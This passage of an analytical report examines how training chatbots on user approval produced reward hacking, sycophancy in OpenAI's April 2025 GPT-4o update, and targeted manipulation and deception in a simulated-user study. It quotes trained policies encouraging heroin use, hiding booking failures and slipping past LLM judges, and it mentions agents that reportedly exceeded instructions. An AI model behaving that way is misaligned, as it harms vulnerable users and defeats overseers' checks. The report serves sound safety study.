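Like Chai's best-of-4, this is safer than reinforcement learning because the user-signal models only help choose among replies that existing chatbots generated. The preference model also has more influence on the choice.

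A bias can still build up from version to version. Suppose one reply in ten ends by thanking the user, and selection raises the odds of such an ending by half with each version. After eight versions, nearly three quarters of replies would end that way. The team watches for this by comparing how often particular phrases, lists and emoji occur in accepted and rejected replies, and by tracking the same features after each stage of training. These checks catch only the habits someone has thought to count, so they would miss a shortage of clarifying questions, for example, if the team didn't measure it.

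The minimum score that a reply needs to enter the training set could also reintroduce differences in approval between types of chat. If the user-signal scores count towards that minimum, prompts from well-liked types of chat will pass more often, and the training set will skew towards romance. The report doesn't say whether they count.

### Emoji the reward model couldn't see

When a chatbot develops an unwanted behavior in training, developers usually suspect the reward model. Nie and colleagues tested this suspicion by removing every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so that a reply got the same score with five emoji as with none. They then ran reinforcement learning as usual. Over 120 steps, the average number of emoji per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48.

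The reward model couldn't have been rewarding the emoji themselves. The researchers conclude that the habit came from the conversation history. Language models imitate the style of the text they continue, and the training prompts contained earlier replies with emoji. Developers therefore have to clean up the prompts as well as the reward model.

The history in the prompts is a likely source of the emoji, but it doesn't fully explain why they became more common during training. The prompts were fixed, so imitation alone would give a steady rate, and the reward must have favoured some change that also increased emoji use. For example, the reward model still received exclamation marks and excited wording as input, and a policy that learns to write more excitedly will probably use more emoji, whether or not the emoji themselves raise the reward. The report doesn't describe a run with emoji also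 removed from the prompts, which would have shown how much the history contributes.

If the history does matter, repeated training cycles could amplify its effect. When a version uses more emoji, its conversations contain more of them, and those conversations become prompts for training the next version. The recent prompts that did so well in the A/B test pass on the latest patterns fastest.

Nie and colleagues now clean the prompts before training. Their best evidence that this helps comes from stock phrases such as "OMG", which the chatbot was using in about 4% of its replies. They wrote a program that removes or thins out such phrases in the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement learning prompts, and repetitive phrases in live chats fell by 60%. Because the program cleaned both, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from cleaning the prompts.

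## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025: thumbs data and sycophancy

Meta's reward models gave version 12 high scores, but an A/B test showed that users didn't like it. Five months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that did well in its A/B test but failed after its public release. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what pleased them at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. OpenAI withdrew it within days and named thumbs data as a likely contributor. The case is much better known than that of Meta's goodbyes, but OpenAI has published far less about it.

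### From rollout to rollback

The company explained itself twice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out on 29 April 2025, and the longer OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, added an inside view for the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Their accounts give this sequence:

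- Late March. OpenAI releases the previous update, which staff call GG.
- Before the April launch. Engineers build many candidates and keep the handful that score highest on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B test, a version called HH stands out. Users prefer its replies and are more likely to come back daily.
- Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. OpenAI rolls out HH to everyone.
- Sunday 27 April. After two days of complaints, the company decides to withdraw HH. Late that night it edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, as a quick partial fix.
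- Monday 28 April. OpenAI starts switching users back to GG, which takes about 24 hours.

One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. Another said they felt like both a god and a prophet. ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful" and told the user they were "stepping into something very big", in a reply quoted in Lambert's *Lecture 9*. OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

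### What OpenAI blamed

In April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In May, it explained in more detail that the update had combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

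Adding another reward to the total weakens the primary reward's influence, even if the primary reward itself is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model that predicts thumbs ratings gives them 0.5 and 0.8. With 30% of the weight on the thumbs model and the rest on the primary reward, the honest reply scores 0.71 and the flattering one 0.66, so the honest reply's lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. If two other changes each add 0.03 to the flattering reply's score, it scores 0.01 higher than the honest one, and training starts to favour it.

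In this example, any one of the three changes alone would have left the honest reply ahead. This matches OpenAI's account, in which each change looked beneficial by itself. Removing any one of the three would also put the honest reply back ahead, so no one change is solely to blame.

Lambert goes further than OpenAI and describes the thumbs signal as overpowering the primary rewards. His stated intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. That seems plausible here, because a chatbot can learn to praise any plan on any subject more easily than it can gain the knowledge to be right more often.

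### What is known and what is guessed

OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs, the updated model flattered people, and the company withdrew it. OpenAI linked the flattery to the thumbs reward in an "early assessment", but it has published no ablation, an experiment that retrains the model without one ingredient to see what changes. It also hasn't disclosed how much weight the thumbs signal had or how well it predicted anything, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs data. By contrast, Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta AI with three different heart weights and showed that goodbyes increased with the weight.

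Although OpenAI doesn't call the new signal a reward model, it almost certainly was one, since users haven't yet rated the replies written during training.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They write that the teams who examined HH found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. This may well be right, but no published data support it, and "exchanges users liked" could cover more than thumbs. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on another user signal, people's choices between two replies shown side by side. ChatGPT ran these comparisons millions of times a day, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Users can pick the more flattering reply in these comparisons too.

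Some of the sycophancy was older than the April update. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. That includes GG, the version the company had just restored. In March, before HH went out, Altman and others were getting puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. If GG was sycophantic too, the thumbs signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

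It isn't clear whether OpenAI had used thumbs data this way before. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that it apparently hadn't, after collecting the data for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought this was the first time. But OpenAI's April explanation describes thumbs data as one of the signals it already used to teach its models. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in another way, such as choosing examples for fine-tuning.

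Memory and the system prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, reproduced a system prompt line that OpenAI deleted in Sunday's quick fix. The line told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on, which could make a model already inclined to please more sycophantic. But if the line was in place before April, it can't by itself explain why the behaviour changed.

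### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had several checks in place, and only one of them gave any warning.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
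| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff's sense of how the model behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users liked it |

None of OpenAI's launch tests for the update measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own. A basic test isn't hard to build. The tester gives the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and checks whether the verdict changes.

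The A/B test could not reveal the sycophancy, because a test judged by user approval can't expose a fault that users approve of. Suppose that people who describe a bad business plan approve of 60% of candid replies and 80% of flattering ones. If the old version flatters them 10% of the time and the new one 50%, approval rises from 62% to 70%, which the test would record as an improvement. Running it on more users would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion that the new version is better.

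The test was also a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had learned from. A policy over-optimised for approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, much as version 12 did with Meta's second preference model.

Return visits didn't expose the sycophancy either. At Chai, thirty-day retention data showed a weakness that conversation length had hidden, and OpenAI promised in its April explanation to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. But people came back more often with HH, at least during the test. If people come back for the flattery, it will raise retention and look like a success.

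The public objected within two days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the complaints to OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a small minority whose views an average would hide. Another likely reason for the complaints is that flattery is much easier to recognise when it is aimed at somebody else. People in an A/B test see only the praise addressed to them, and may think they have earned it. After the launch, users could see what the chatbot had told other people and test it with deliberately silly ideas.

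Two accounts differ on what OpenAI's testers warned about before the launch. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and excessive in its praise, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If so, the warning was much more specific than "slightly off".

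OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it, and has since called that the wrong decision. Willison considers the biggest mistake to be that the company put automated tests and A/B results ahead of its testers' judgement. The decision is understandable, since OpenAI had numbers from real users in favour of launching and only its testers' feeling against it.

### Should thumbs be a reward at all?

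OpenAI still called thumbs data often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". That reason supports only the thumbs-down, which may point to a wrong fact or broken code. A thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the reply. Thumbs-downs can mislead too, since users in WildChat also complained about correct refusals.

Lowe was glad that OpenAI had published the details, but he thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was harsher. He argued that rewarding a model for thumbs will produce sycophancy to an absurd degree, and that the same method will fail in other cases where users reward things they would not endorse on reflection. He wanted OpenAI to stop using yes-or-no feedback as a reward and use it only for assessment, and he noted that the company had not promised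 to do so.

Lowe's caution seems justified. Thumbs have other known faults, such as users tending to give them at the end of a chat, and later experiments with simulated users suggest that a policy can learn to manipulate the people most susceptible to it. But neither critic had evidence that thumbs must fail even when they have a small weight and are limited by stronger rewards. OpenAI's account is compatible with the thumbs signal being tolerable without the several other changes introduced alongside it.

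Using thumbs data only to assess models is safer than training on it, but still risky. OpenAI's last decision went wrong at the assessment stage. A company that picks the best-liked of a handful of candidate models is doing best-of-N selection on whole chatbots instead of individual replies. This favors the same behavior as reinforcement learning on thumbs data, though more weakly.

### What OpenAI changed

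After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good.

The promise about announcements is the easiest to check. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes a small change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, to make it more conversational and better at adapting its tone to the context. In April 2025, OpenAI might not have announced a change like that. However, the note doesn't mention any limitations.

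OpenAI still seems to use user signals as a reward. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-4o's popularity led engineers to keep relying on them in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Those updates may include the April one, which would weaken the report as evidence of current practice. Commercial pressure to please users continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that its remaining fans, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users on a given day, were protesting, partly because of the new model's colder manner.

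OpenAI also uses user reactions to look for faults in ChatGPT, and says it doesn't treat user sentiment as something to optimise. On its alignment blog, it describes having AI judges search past conversations for signs that the user's mood got worse, then examine whether ChatGPT had caused this. This is a sensible way to find faults that annoy people, but it would probably have missed most of what went wrong in April 2025, because users' moods don't get worse when they are flattered.

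GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, is the best evidence that a model's behaviour can now block its launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but did poorly on alignment tests. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The two reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the release or scrapped it.

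Deception was on the 2025 list of problems that should block a launch, but that year OpenAI used its measurements of deception mostly to track progress. Here, deception helped to block the launch of a model more capable than its predecessor, which is a real improvement. However, OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

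The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than the one in April 2025, because the model failed tests that OpenAI had built to measure the problem. In April 2025, HH passed every test it was given, users liked it, and the only objection came from staff who thought it felt wrong. OpenAI has promised to stop a launch in that situation too, but there is no public case yet of it having to do so.

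## Simulated users: when approval rewards manipulation

Thumbs data was only one of several rewards behind OpenAI's GPT-4o update, so that case can't show how heavy training on user approval alone would change a chatbot. A live experiment could show this, but researchers would have to keep giving the chatbot to real people as its behavior got worse, including people asking for help with addiction or violence.

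In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on simulated users instead. Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the replies.

### Training on approval alone

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations. The policy replied, and the simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labelled the top sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They usually ran 160 conversations per environment, so ten received each label. They trained the policy on these labels, and the new policy wrote the replies for the next round.

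The training method was KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a relative of direct preference optimisation that works with unpaired data. Because KTO has no second reply to compare against, it compares each reply's change in probability with the average change across the policy's replies. Training aims to push the change above that average for a thumbs-up reply and below it for a thumbs-down reply.

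The table shows what the policy learned when every user was susceptible, meaning that harmful or dishonest replies could win their approval. It gives the average ratings in each setting before and after training.

| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user tempted by drugs, theft or gambling wants encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips | 4.3 | 8.6 |
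| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and only the chatbot sees the error | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, then reports back | To leave out the risks, so that more users go ahead | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Political questions | The user's wording gives away their politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

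In one therapy conversation, a chef who has survived an overdose asks whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained policy replies that a small hit is a great idea. In an action-advice conversation, it tells a transplant patient that missing one dose of anti-rejection medicine won't make a huge difference.

Before training, the policy rarely behaved this badly, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters.

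Some of the manipulation carried over to settings the policy had not trained on. After training only on action advice, the policy also lied about bookings, and its ratings in that setting rose from 2.9 to 7.7.

### When only two users in a hundred are susceptible

Many people who confide in a chatbot about a drug problem would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users still rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour, while the others rewarded advice against it. The policy received notes on each user's background, which described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

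When only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. In one example, Mateo is a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Two versions of him send the same message, and the notes about them differ only in character traits. The policy offers to help the independent Mateo find the causes of his anger. It tells the gullible Mateo that his staff and family are to blame and that he should yell at them more often.

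The policy could single out susceptible users without an explicit label. In a follow-up with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

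Averaging over users hides this almost completely. The table gives the average ratings for three versions of the policy, and the last column combines them for a population in which 2% of users are susceptible.

| Version of the policy | Susceptible users | Other users | Average at 2% susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.74 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.13 |
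| Trained with all susceptible | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.56 |

Training with 2% susceptible users raised the overall average by 0.39, and only 0.04 of that came from the susceptible users. A company watching its approval rate would see a slightly more popular chatbot. Splitting the figures by group wouldn't expose the problem, because approval rose in both groups. The company would have to measure harm separately and look for it among the susceptible 2% of users.

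*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers' online summary of their paper of the same name, reports that susceptible users got about as much harmful advice when they made up 2% of users as when they made up more. At 2%, the policy seems to have exploited them less fully, since their approval rose only about half as much as when every user was susceptible. The researchers also argue that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. If so, a popular app is at greater risk than a small one, because 2% of a million rated conversations is 20,000 examples.

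### Standard tests found little

Williams and colleagues tested the trained policies on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test measures how much the accuracy of quiz answers changes when the user suggests or doubts an answer. The second measures how much the policy's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user says they like it, dislike it or wrote it. The toxicity test measures the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

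| Version of the policy | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The policy that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained one. The test prompts contain nothing that marks the user as susceptible, so the policy treats the tester like any other user. Adding such a cue might expose the behaviour, but a company wouldn't know which cue to add, and it could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour.

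The researchers also asked a policy trained with 10% susceptible users to write out its reasoning before answering, and the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, according to the notes, yet only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. A monitor looking for hostile motives would miss most of this, but checking the plan itself would work better because the reasoning often included decisions to hide the risks.

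### Two remedies that fell short

The first remedy was to add ordinary safety data from two public datasets of preferred and rejected replies to the training examples. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the examples. But it improved the test scores, as the table shows, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

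The second approach was to have GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove the harmful ones. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a long list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

The filtering failed in two ways. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the policy learned the behaviour anyway because mildly indulgent replies still earned higher ratings than candid ones in the conversations that remained. Training kept making the policy more indulgent, until the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. In these two settings, the judge would have been more useful as a live filter, because it could have blocked most of the harmful replies before users saw them.

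In booking help, the judge stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the policy learned a subtler way to hide failures. One user is considering a film festival but worries that the subtitles will be tiring. After the booking tool fails, the policy agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the failure. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let such replies through. Users would also find this harder to detect than a false booking, which they would discover on arrival.

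### Faulty feedback and a faulty model of feedback

Meta's heart model scored goodbyes highly even when the user wasn't leaving, although users probably wouldn't have given those goodbyes a heart. That is a prediction error. In the simulated therapy talk, the policy learned from the users' ratings themselves, and the susceptible users really did rate the harmful replies highly. With all three quantities on the same scale, the two problems add up:

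score − benefit = (score − approval) + (approval − benefit)

Score is the reward model's prediction of how the user would rate a reply, approval is how the user would actually rate it, and benefit is how much good it does them. More data or a larger reward model can shrink the gap between score and approval. The gap between approval and benefit would remain even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly.

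A more accurate reward model can make the problem worse. A reward model that couldn't tell susceptible users from the others would have to score each kind of reply by its average rating across all users. At 2% susceptible, the untrained policy averages 6.74 and the policy that encourages everyone averages 1.56, so training would favour candour for all. By these ratings, encouraging everyone would score higher only if more than about 55% of users were susceptible. But a reward model that can identify the susceptible users rewards the policy for treating them differently.

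Hiding users' background from the reward model might therefore prevent some targeting, though their messages could still reveal it. It would make no difference in booking help, where no user can see the error. Williams and colleagues similarly point out that paid annotators are harder to target because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its replies.

Closing the second gap requires changing the feedback. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. Someone who learns that the restaurant has no table for them is unlikely to approve of the message that confirmed the booking. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this produced better outcomes for users than immediate ratings did, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on predicting the consequences correctly, which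 is harder for advice about an addiction than for a restaurant booking.

### Would real users reward this?

The simulated users' preferences came from their instructions. In the overspending conversations, for example, the instructions said that a susceptible user would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The experiment therefore assumed that such users reward encouragement. It found that the chatbot learned through training to give this encouragement, and only to the users who rewarded it.

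Two of the settings also make it hard for an honest policy to earn high ratings. The booking tool always fails, and users dislike errors. In action advice, users who take the harmful action always enjoy it. Williams and colleagues concede that both settings are unrealistic, and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it would. A real booking tool would usually work, so honesty would earn high ratings most of the time, but lying would still earn higher ratings whenever the tool failed.

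Some evidence suggests that real users approve of replies that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for them or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those flagged as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

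This makes the assumption about a susceptible minority more plausible. It doesn't show that the flagged behaviour caused the approval, because such conversations are concentrated in personal topics, where users may give a thumbs-up more readily anyway. Sharma and colleagues also didn't train a chatbot on the ratings.

Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people in support of their findings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that ordinary training on human preferences made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, without making it right more often. A group that included one of the simulated-user study's lead authors later re-examined that paper's code and found serious faults in the setup.

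One of the tasks was to answer questions about long stories. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, so the policy usually couldn't know the answer, and the reward model didn't see the story at all. Often the policy could do no better than invent a persuasive answer. The group repeated the experiment, giving the policy the full stories and the reward model the text it had lacked. They also used a newer policy model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup.

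The group repeated only one version of one task and didn't rerun the tests on people. When they put the missing-text problem back, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the new model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered. Wen's team replied that cutting texts short is common, and that they had withheld the story to imitate raters without time to read it. Neither side doubts that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people. But Wen's study is now weak evidence that ordinary training on annotators' judgements has this effect, and Williams and colleagues have lost much of the evidence from real raters that supported their findings.

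### Larger models and another training method

The models' age is another reason for caution, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 date from 2024. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated users of whom half were susceptible. These models are no newer than the original ones, so the results show what changes with size but not how current models would behave.

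In therapy talk, larger models exploited susceptible users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), and they often found safe replies that those users also rated highly. In action advice and political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features such as the therapist role and whether the model has to infer what users want to hear from their wording. Larger models are probably better at that kind of inference, so greater capability alone does not protect users from exploitation.

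Most safety tests run before training didn't predict which models would become exploitative. A sycophancy test did predict this for action advice, where models that scored as less sycophantic exploited users less (−0.87).

The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues selected the most extreme ratings from 160 prompts, so a single unusual harmful reply could become a training example. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same prompt using GRPO, which Meta also used for its characters. They argue that this method mostly strengthens what a model already tends to write, so the model's earlier safety training offers some protection. That protection is weaker for a model that already writes harmful replies fairly often.

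## How hard each system pushed on its reward model, and which safeguards worked

Researchers usually measure how far optimisation has moved a policy's replies by the KL divergence, whose unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. For best-of-N there is a simple limit:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing among four drafts, as Chai originally did, can therefore move the replies by at most 0.64 nats. The limit is 1.84 nats for the sixteen drafts Chai used later and 2.05 nats for BlenderBot's twenty.

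Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had for years treated as the exact distance, is only an upper limit. Suppose a chatbot answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often. Even a version that always gives the better answer is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, away from it, however many drafts it writes, while the formula gives 1.84 nats for sixteen drafts. The formula is nearly exact for longer replies because they hardly ever repeat word for word.

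Best-of-N also can't make any reply more than N times as likely as it was. With four drafts, a phrase that appeared in one reply in a thousand can appear in at most four in a thousand. The reward model can also score the selected reply above an ordinary one at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four drafts and 94% for sixteen. With four drafts, the ordinary reply is a fifth draw from the same model, so it has a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five.

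### The curves from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of what happens as the distance grows. The experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now very old. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges and labelled about 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models. The large model could score any reply, so they used its scores as the measure of true quality, which rose and then fell as the distance grew.

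With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-N: quality = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

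For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-N quality peaks at 1 when d = α/2β = 2, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 drafts. Quality is 0.64 with four drafts and 0.90 with sixteen. With 60,000 drafts it falls back to 0.66, about the same as with four.

Each method needs its own fit, so the same constants don't carry over to the second formula, where they would put the peak at d = 20, or about 400 nats. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL at all, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL for the same improvement, and a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the score.

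A reward model can overstate an improvement without being hacked. If its errors were independent, normally distributed noise with as much variance as true quality, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality, and quality would keep rising. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as replies become less like the model's training data. Gao and colleagues think this kind of distribution shift explains most of the β term, which shrank as reward models got larger.

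Later work mostly supports the general shape of the reinforcement learning curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality. Training without a separate reward model, as Chai did when it trained on votes, therefore doesn't avoid overoptimisation. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 experiments, however, a benchmark that predicted best-of-N results well could miss a reward model that did badly in reinforcement learning.

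Sources agree less about whether the KL penalty helps. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit and report that the penalty worked much like stopping early, although they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

### Four drafts against thousands of updates

The amount of optimisation probably explains much of why Meta AI's training showed visible reward hacking and Chai's filter did not. This is an inference, because the two systems also differed in their signals, chatbots and users, and neither company tried both methods with the same reward model.

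Repeated selection compounds quickly. If a policy learned to imitate its best-of-4 replies perfectly, and the company then applied best-of-4 to the new policy, the result would be the same as best-of-16. A third round would make it best-of-64 and a fourth best-of-256, which is past the peak in the illustration. Han and colleagues repeated the selection for about 10,000 steps. Each step changed the policy only slightly and a KL penalty held it back, so we can't tell from the number of steps where the policy was on the curve. But a single round of best-of-4 can make a habit at most four times as common as it was originally, and that limit didn't apply to their repeated selection.

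Surprisingly, the overall rate of goodbyes stayed within that limit. Messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and a filter that picked a draft with "bye" whenever one of four drafts contained it would have reached about 2.85%. But selection could hardly have produced the conversation in which the chatbot said goodbye five times in a row to a user typing gibberish. If the original policy answered gibberish with a goodbye 5% of the time, best-of-4 could raise that to 19%. Five in a row would then happen in about one in 4,600 such conversations, if the turns were independent.

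Chai may also appear to have had few problems because the 2023 paper doesn't examine which drafts the filter chose. The BlenderBot team examined its selected replies and found more off-topic questions, so selection can make faults more common too, within the limits described above.

| System | User signal | Use of the reward | Strength of optimisation | First visible symptom | What detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
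| Chai, 2023 | Continuing, not retrying | Best-of-4 | At most 0.64 nats | Longest chats came with the smallest retention gain | Thirty-day test |
| BlenderBot | User's next message | Best-of-20 | At most 2.05 nats | Off-topic questions | A language model's classification of 200 replies per signal |
| WildReward | User's next message | Preference training on the best and worst of eight replies | KL unknown | Reward model favoured harmful compliance before label correction | Test pairs with a known right answer |
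| MiniMax | Paid annotators' behaviour in the app | Reinforcement learning | KL unknown; training stops when variety drops | Clickbait or bland replies in earlier models | Unknown |
| Meta AI | Hearts | Best-of-4, repeated in training | Weight 0.1 or 0.3; about 10,000 steps | Needless goodbyes | Word counts and reading replies |
| Meta's characters, version 12 | Mainly annotators' preferences; role of user signals unclear | Reinforcement learning | KL unknown; win rate of 70.7% | Win rate of 43.7% on testers' chats | Seven-day A/B test |
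| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs | One of several rewards | Weight unknown | Flattery | Some testers, then the public |
| Simulated users | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Repeated training on approval alone | Top and bottom sixteenth of chats in each round | Encouragement of harmful behaviour | Measuring harm directly |

In several rows, the problem was detected using a measure that wasn't part of the reward, such as retention or a count of particular words. The strength column is the weakest part of the record because only the two best-of-N systems have a figure in nats, and those figures were calculated from the formula.

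### A smaller weight or a second condition

Han and colleagues tried several weights as a safeguard, and they call this effective at limiting over-optimisation. It prevented the repeated goodbyes, but the smaller weight produced a worse trade-off.

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 increased hearts by 9.7% and the share of "bye" messages by 1.3 percentage points. Raising it further to 0.3 increased hearts by another 18 points, measured against the same baseline, but "bye" messages by only another 0.8 points. The 9.7% figure has a wide margin of error, so this comparison is rough. Still, there is little sign that a small enough weight would increase hearts without also increasing "bye" messages.

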